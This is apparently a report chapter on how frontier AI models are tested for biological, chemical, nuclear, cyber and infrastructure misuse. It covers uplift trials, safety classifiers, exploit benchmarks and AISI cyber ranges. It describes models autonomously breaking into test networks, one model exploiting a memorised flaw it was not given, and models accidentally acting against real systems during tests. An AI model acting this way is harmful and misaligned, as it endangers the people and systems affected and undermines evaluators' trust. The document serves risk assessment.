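The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and some found questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers ended data collection early for one of those tests and asked participants not to look at answers to the other. They could not completely rule out that the comparison group secretly used AI, although most of those answering written questions were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat. Any such cheating would have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

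### The trial in a laboratory

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest randomised trial so far of whether LLMs help novices with hands-on biology work. Earlier studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

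The 153 volunteers, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests.

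Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence resembling the production of a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

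Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. When planning the trial, the team assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Surveyed subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. If the models had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the group with models would have been expected to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. The trial shows that the work was very hard for beginners, but it is weak evidence that AI did not help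 them.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. In one task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they added after the fact. They estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On their assumptions, the probability of some benefit was about 86%, and a factor above 2.6 was unlikely.

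The implications for the risk of an attack are harder to judge. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found that models made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters evidently believed that much of the risk depends on things a laboratory trial does not measure, such as whether anyone wants to carry out an attack.

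### Why written scores and laboratory results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to base assessments of AI biosecurity risk on evidence. Both used models from around mid-2025, yet one found a large effect and the other found no significant effect on its main measure.

This is partly because some of a model's ability is lost when a novice uses it. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices sometimes rejected correct advice or did not ask for what they needed. But human involvement does not always lower the score. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

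Models seem to help less with laboratory work. Participants in the Active Site trial could get clear step-by-step instructions for some work, but in one task the models often gave wrong answers to specific questions, which a specialist might have spotted. Participants with access to models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

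Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

In the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users of the models did no better than light users, which suggests that low usage does not explain the participants' results. Usage varied greatly, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Four hours of training may not have been enough to teach people how to get good help from the models.

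These explanations have different implications for future models. If wrong answers were the main problem, better models would solve much of it. If beginners do not know what to ask, a model that asks them good questions could help. A lack of manual skill would take longer to overcome, although Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not cover laboratory automation. The trial supplied the laboratory, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so it may overstate what a beginner could do alone. But the models it tested are now well over a year old and were much weaker than those available in December 2026, so the trial should not reassure anyone about current models.

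A low score on written questions is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be much help to anybody in a laboratory. If a model answers them better than virologists do, the provider still needs trials with people to find out whether it would help a lot or very little.

### Results from the latest models

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 contains detailed results from the autumn of 2026. The company ran five kinds of automated test, all on biology:

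| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's mark for notable ability |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Automated design test due for retirement | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 targets | All 10 targets |
| Sequence prediction and design | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | 75th percentile; a second mark is the best participant |
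| Prediction of protein properties | Better than a specialised protein model | The specialised model's score |

The model passed at least the lower mark in every test except one, which the company no longer trusts. Recent models also scored too similarly on the virology questions to be told apart. On the updated version of that test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

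Automated tests could therefore no longer show that the model was safe, and Anthropic relied on human judgement to decide that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Specialists reported that the model rarely produced original ideas, did not challenge weak questions and made errors that only an expert would notice.

Many of those observations came from the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the released model. If so, the tests underestimated the released model on the points that kept it below the threshold. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the released version, but acknowledges that the issue modestly reduces its confidence.

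An exercise on protecting crops gave less reassuring results. Frontier Design Group paired PhD biologists with skilled AI users and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some, but not all, of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Because the goal was defensive, the organisers could study a demanding research task without asking anyone to design a weapon.

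Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reported that two of the three teams without specialist knowledge outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In a repeat of the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

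With only five or six teams, a change in their order may be due to chance. Neither exercise had a group working without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate. Even so, both results suggest that the model can replace some specialist knowledge for people who already have a doctorate, which is close to what CB-2 covers. Anthropic called the Mythos 5 exercise the strongest signal for CB-2 from any single evaluation, and said its decision that Mythos 5 was below the threshold was much less clear than for earlier models.

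Other companies have also had to decide without firm evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of the harm from CBRN scenarios were "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

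Once a provider has applied the safeguards for a threshold, it has less reason to find out whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing the question in such cases. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but the public and regulators learn less about how dangerous the model would be without them.

Some developers publish no chemical or biological evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers in July and listed more than ten such evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

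### Chemistry

Companies usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, which can make the evidence on chemistry look stronger than it is. The decision on ChatGPT agent covered both fields, but OpenAI's stated reason concerned biological harm. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biology.

The most informative public study is a trial that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5. Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently on a task involving a novel chemical threat, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reported that the model gave significant uplift over the internet-only group, and rated the overall uplift as moderate. It did not publish the individual scores or a margin of error with this finding.

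A trial with ten participants can be enough to detect a very large effect. If seven people use the model and three do not, there are 120 ways to choose the three. If the model made no difference, the probability that all seven would outscore all three by chance is therefore 1 in 120. However, if the comparison group came out ahead in three of the 21 possible pairings between a person with the model and a person without, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model would rise to 7 in 120, or 5.8%, which is above the usual 5% limit. One unusually good chemist in the comparison group could therefore change the conclusion, and a trial of this size cannot measure uplift precisely.

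Specialists who questioned Mythos 5 about chemistry rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating for biology. For Mythos 5.1, the published evidence on chemical misuse is mainly specialists' ratings, including those of the three chemists who disagreed about how much it helped them. The card has no new controlled trial in chemistry, and it includes an organic chemistry benchmark only as a measure of the model's usefulness to scientists.

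No public evidence for chemistry is comparable to the Active Site trial. Anthropic's focus on threats with the largest possible consequences may partly explain this imbalance, since some biological agents can spread from person to person and chemicals cannot. The Code still requires providers to consider chemical weapons. If the specialists' ratings are right, a company that infers chemical risk from biology results could underestimate it.

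### Nuclear and radiological knowledge

Governments classify much of the knowledge needed for modern nuclear weapons, so an AI company cannot write realistic test questions about it or check a model's answers. A government expert who marked an answer as correct in an open test would risk confirming classified information.

One way round this is a proxy test, which uses similar but unclassified material. Testers might ask difficult questions about reactor physics or nuclear engineering, on the assumption that a model which fails them will also fail questions about weapons. A high score is harder to interpret, because the classified part of the problem may be the most difficult. Independent scientists can judge whether a harmless virus is a fair substitute for a dangerous one, but only people with security clearance can judge a proxy for classified knowledge, and they may be unable to explain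 their judgement.

Published results are scarce. According to the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind's tests covered nuclear and radiological capabilities as well as chemical and biological ones, and included multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear or radiological section, although the company's compliance framework covers both.

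The alternative is to test the model in a classified environment. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Government specialists could question the model there without telling the company what they knew.

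The NNSA has not disclosed how much the models knew or whether they could help anyone build a weapon. After a year of red-teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it as a safeguard.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier was right 96% of the time.

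This result shows how well the classifier recognises certain conversations, not how dangerous the model's knowledge is. The test was also a proxy, since it used invented conversations and a list of signs that left out more sensitive information. In real use, questions about weapons are presumably rare, so even a small rate of false alarms could affect many legitimate users. Anthropic said early data from real conversations suggested the classifier worked well.

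Some critics doubt that chatbots add much to nuclear risk. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that the basic science is about 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. This is a good argument about states, which have the money and industry to work through the remaining problems. It also suggests that tests for nuclear misuse should measure whether a model removes an obstacle that stops people, since lack of knowledge is only one of several obstacles. The argument applies less well to radiological weapons, which do not require a nuclear explosion. Public evidence on these weapons is too limited to say whether models make a difference.

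### What the AI Office can see

The AI Office can see more about biology and chemistry testing than the public can, through Model Reports and its power to demand documents. Anthropic published only a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, but public redactions need not apply to a regulator.

The NNSA's work is different, because Anthropic probably does not have the most important information either. Government staff did the red-teaming and gave the company a list they had selected for sharing. Anthropic can give the AI Office the classifier's test results and perhaps the list, if the terms on which it received the list allow. Only the US government could release the questions and findings it did not share with Anthropic, and EU law gives the Commission no power to demand them.

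Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the same way. Such work would improve safety at American companies, but it might not give European regulators any more information. It would suit a European developer such as Mistral AI less well, because the company would have to let a foreign weapons agency examine its model.

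France is the only EU member state with nuclear weapons, and its authorities have the knowledge to run a similar exercise. They could test a model in a secure setting and give the AI Office an unclassified conclusion. The Commission's CBRN contractors could add proxy tests, but without access to classified information they would struggle, as the companies do, to show that the proxies were realistic.

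Even without access to secret information, the AI Office could ask a provider which version of its model a government tested, when, whether safeguards were switched off, and what overall conclusion the provider received. These details matter because models change quickly, so a reassuring result for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 would be very little evidence about a model released in late 2026.

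## Testing for cyber misuse

Testers can check a cyber-attack much more directly than a plan for a biological weapon. They build a copy of a computer system, let the model attack it and use a program to confirm whether the attack worked. They seldom need to use a harmless stand-in or ask an expert to judge a written plan.

Results from cyber tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Cyber tests range from short puzzles to attacks on whole networks, and several of the narrower tests no longer distinguish between the best models.

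### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text (the flag) behind a deliberate weakness in a small system. The model receives access to the system, some standard software and an instruction to find the flag. It succeeds if it submits the right text, which a program can check. Its score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

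AISI uses 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores from another AISI comparison: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score differed by about four points between the two comparisons, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

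Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute was moving beyond such puzzles because they are unrealistic, not very complex, and hardly represent the monitoring that an attacker would face. A low score is still useful, because a model that cannot get past one planted weakness is unlikely to get through a whole network. But OpenAI has retired its own set of puzzles because recent models score too close to the maximum.

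### Known flaws in real software

In benchmarks of known flaws, the model receives a version of a real program from before its developers fixed the flaw, usually with a description of the problem. It must write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes several of these benchmarks and shows how much their scoring differs. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives the developers' fix for each flaw. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is full control of the affected program. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and its score combines the progress made across all of them. If any attempt gains full control, the model receives all the marks for that flaw.

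ExploitGym is larger, with 869 challenges covering ordinary programs, the same browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. It is also stricter, because it gives no credit for partial progress. The model must take control of a remote target, and a second AI system must confirm that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested, but 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The two benchmarks test different software vulnerabilities, but their scoring rules probably account for part of the gap. A provider that writes "the model must score below 50%" into a risk tier therefore also has to specify the number of attempts and the rule on partial credit.

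Known flaws are also weak test material because they may appear in the model's training data. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI acknowledged that memorisation may have inflated the score and built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also used two previously unreported flaws. Memorisation therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

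Another way to avoid memorisation is to use private software. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs derived from 19 that its makers developed privately. The model solves a challenge only if it meets all six objectives for that program.

Anthropic uses some of the same tests. Its September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on open-source software and the Firefox browser. Across all of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

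### Discovering unknown flaws

Tests of discovery give the model a program and ask it to find a flaw as well as exploit it, which is harder than exploiting a flaw somebody else has found. SEC-bench Pro uses 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines, which the testers know about but do not point out to the model. Marking is difficult even when the testers know the flaw, because a model may crash the program for an unrelated reason. OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably identify the cause of a crash, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI had another AI agent audit the results and reported this improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

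In the hardest version, the model has to find zero-days, which are unreported flaws that the software's developers have had no time to fix. Testers give the model current software and a goal, such as reading data it has no permission to see. They count the targets it compromises rather than the share of flaws it finds, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

The security company Irregular tests models in this way with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Some of them also allow a known flaw if the model can exploit it in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models by the difficulty that the company had predicted for each challenge:

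| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people evidently can't predict very reliably what a model will find difficult. This is a reason to be careful with a risk tier that depends on difficulty labels. The complete failure on elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only seven.

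OpenAI's own specialists gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in each. The model could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The specialists supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

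These results seem to conflict with Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. In Irregular's browser example, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the attack would have been incomplete in ordinary use. The results may differ because the teams chose different targets or used different amounts of computing power. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws. That is the right decision for security, but it prevents outsiders from settling the question or verifying the most serious result in the system card.

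### Attacks on a practice network

A flaw in one program is rarely enough to attack an organisation. AISI notes that real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI and others test whether models can carry out such attacks in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of computer networks.

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, with weaknesses planted along the way. The model starts with network access and a goal, and testers record how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the end. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run in AISI's comparison of models up to February 2026 reached step 22.

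Within months, AISI found that models could finish the range. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed them in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first to complete AISI's industrial range. It had the same name as the version AISI had tested earlier, so regulators need to know exactly which version produced a test result.

Ten attempts could show that both models were able to complete the attack, but were too few to show which was more dangerous. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would still appear by chance about 26% of the time.

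AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains and many of the protections that security specialists recommend, and nobody planted a way in. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

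Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

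With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate *p* is about 78%, the solution of *p*^12 = 0.05. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the bound is 76%, but this counts only runs that finished. The true rate could be lower if some of the unfinished runs would have failed.

A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this, and AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

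### Which tests still separate the best models

The table compares the same two generations of OpenAI's models across tests by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks, and its CyScenarioBench has 10 long attack scenarios. Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test in which the model attacks 22 pieces of software, all but one through previously unknown flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
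|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

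The tests on which models score at or near 100% cannot measure any further improvement. One is SRE-Bench, which OpenAI introduced in the same system card that reported a score of 99.2% on it, and another is ExploitBench. Scores can still rise on tests that use real, current software, partly because the tests' makers can replace the targets as developers fix them. They can also rise on ExploitGym, though the software flaws it uses are already known.

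Zero Energy was too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next, so its success rate never rose gradually. AISI could still compare models by time and cost, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% as much of each as GPT-6 Astra. Lower costs matter because more attackers can afford to repeat an attack against more targets. Irregular also found that each success by GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

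OpenAI has replaced the puzzles and the benchmark it used to test for its High level with harder tests for Critical, the highest level in its framework. Two of its models have now reached Critical, so tests that show only whether a model has reached that level will soon be of little use for comparing new releases.

### What a practice network leaves out

AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers, but it still had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder.

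Even a modest chance of detection at each step can add up over a long attack. Suppose that a model would otherwise always complete a 32-step attack, but that defenders have a probability *d* of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack's chance of success is then (1 − *d*)^32, which is about 72% if *d* is 1% and about 19% if *d* is 5%. Real steps are neither equally visible nor independent, so these figures are only illustrative. GPT-6 Astra made no progress at evading detection in Irregular's tests, which suggests that evasion is one of its weaker skills.

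Not every organisation has defenders that good. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described two exercises in which its human red teams gained extensive control of critical infrastructure organisations' networks. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are not a representative sample, but a cyber range without defenders may be a fair model of some real networks.

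A failed attack on a cyber range also has no consequences, because testers can reset the network and start another run. A criminal who fails may alert the target, lose access that took weeks to obtain or attract the police. A score based on repeated attempts is therefore more relevant to attackers who can try many victims than to those who need to get into a particular organisation.

Zero Energy had other features that made the attack easier. AISI switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected services from a better position than the designers had intended. AISI was right to disclose this mistake, because it meant the models did not have to overcome all the intended defences. But real networks contain mistakes too, and this one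 occurred in a range that specialists had spent months designing and securing.

Some of the differences make real networks easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. It was also small and ran entirely on its own computers, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A model that can break into Zero Energy may therefore be better or worse at attacking a typical company, and the test doesn't show exactly how much.

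The models also worked without human operators. A skilled criminal could choose the target, notice when the model was wasting time and supply knowledge it lacked, so results from autonomous runs may understate the danger from such an attacker. AISI expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results, as could better supporting software or a larger budget.

### Do the results carry over to real networks?

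A sceptic can argue from these omissions that ranges measure success at an artificial exercise. The designers decide what the network contains and often plant a route through it, and nobody defends it. This was a good objection to The Last Ones, and completing that range did not prove that a model could break into a well-run company. The objection also explains why AISI later built a range without a planted route.

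Evidence from real software has weakened the objection by showing that models can find flaws that nobody planted for them. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 security flaws in Firefox, some of them up to 20 years old. Generations of specialists had already examined that code. During Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and a modern mobile phone.

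These results do not fully answer the objection about defenders. A model can study a browser's code indefinitely without anyone noticing, but the attacker still has to deliver the exploit to a victim and move through the victim's network. Cyber ranges test those later stages, but without the defenders a real intruder might face. Together, the results show that leading models can find new flaws in real products and can get through a reasonably secure network when nobody responds. How often they would succeed against a competent security team remains uncertain.

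Models have also accidentally acted against real systems and people during tests. After one such incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The uncertainty does not justify waiting for a perfect test. The UK's NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. A provider applying the Code's safety margin should reason similarly. If its cyber range differs from a real network mainly in having no defenders, the provider can allow for defenders in its risk estimate, but it needs evidence of how well the likely victims defend themselves.

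### The same skill in defenders' hands

Security staff and attackers look for the same flaws in the same way, and differ only in whether they fix the flaws or exploit them. Even writing an exploit can be defensive, because a working demonstration helps convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra write reports on the flaws it had found and propose fixes, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

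AISI has used models to help defend its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff had a range of frontier models search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems. An attacker could use the same kind of search to find ways into someone else's platform.

A high score on a cyber test therefore indicates both a risk of misuse and a capability that customers may want. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they set thresholds and choose safeguards. A company that blocked all security work would deprive defenders of help, while attackers would look for another model.

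Companies try to separate tasks that mainly help defenders from tasks that mainly help attackers. Android Central reported that GPT-6 Astra could review code for security problems at launch, but that OpenAI blocked ordinary users from creating exploits with it. Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws and reserves a less restricted version for vetted users. Tests that score the discovery and exploitation of flaws separately fit this distinction better than tests that give a single overall score.

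The misuse risk also depends on whether a model is good at analyzing source code or compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled program. Progress in reverse engineering may therefore help attackers more than similar progress in finding flaws in source code, although defenders also use reverse engineering to study malicious software.

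### Measuring help to attackers

A capability score does not measure how much more attackers can achieve with a model than they already can without it. Both the Code's definition of cyber offence risk and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold require that comparison.

An uplift study could provide it, with two groups attacking the same practice network and only one using the model. The result would be easier to verify than in biology, since a program can confirm whether each participant reached the goal. In the hospital scenario, the participants should resemble the five fraudsters. A trial with professional hackers would instead measure how much faster or further people who are already dangerous can get with the model.

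AISI's Zero Energy test did not include people, so it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But it has clear implications for beginners, because an agent that can complete an attack from a single goal does not need its user to ask the right questions or carry out its advice. In the biology trials, novices wasted much of a model's ability because they could not do one or the other. With such an agent, a beginner would mainly need access to a version without safeguards and enough skill to set it up. The autonomous result is much less informative about uplift for experts, whose own ideas could add to the model's.

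The size of the uplift also depends on what else attackers can use. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so attackers can download these models and remove their safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In December, it found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

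A provider could argue that a closed model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives attackers little that they cannot already download. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but not if every provider relies on it, so a fixed baseline like those OpenAI and Anthropic use in biology would make sense for cyber risk too. The argument does not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is well ahead of the open models.

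A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, which the fraudsters in the hospital scenario could easily afford. The example tier for that scenario required a success rate of at least half within a week, and the model succeeded every time on Zero Energy, usually in less than a day. If the hospital's network were similar and unmonitored, the model on its own would be well past the tier. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which would be in place on the fraudsters' ordinary account.

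## Testing for attacks on critical infrastructure

A test on a cyber range such as Zero Energy ends when the model controls the target computers. Few public tests check whether a model could then cause physical harm at a power station or waterworks, where it would have to make the machinery behave dangerously and keep it doing so while automatic protections and staff tried to correct it.

### Why a break-in is not yet a blackout

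Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Controllers, which are small industrial computers, do much of this work. They read sensors, calculate what to do next and send commands to pumps, valves or switches. The equipment responds, the sensor readings change and the cycle starts again.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) notes that in systems that run critical infrastructure, availability, physical safety and reliability matter more than keeping data secret, which is a higher priority in office systems. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, says that plants run continuously, often with old equipment, and leave security staff little time for testing.

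Suppose an intruder changes one number in the controller that regulates the water level in a tank. The number may be unrelated to the level, or the controller may overwrite it a moment later. If the level does rise, an automatic safety system may drain the tank, or an operator may notice and take manual control.

Attacks on US water systems in July 2026 also had mixed results. Not every intrusion interrupted service, according to the security company LevelBlue, but some caused flooding or a loss of pressure, and some communities had to boil their water. A test that counts every break-in as a physical attack would therefore overstate the danger. But Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that a failed attack can also do harm, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic.

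### AISI's industrial range

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it has seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, yet models took longer to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI warned against taking this as evidence that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office computing. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 did not complete the range that spring either.

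A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The count also does not show whether the other seven attempts failed in the office network or at the industrial equipment, which matters a great deal for judging this risk.

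Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower is undefended. AISI concluded that autonomous cyber capability was advancing quickly, but it did not conclude that a model could attack a defended plant.

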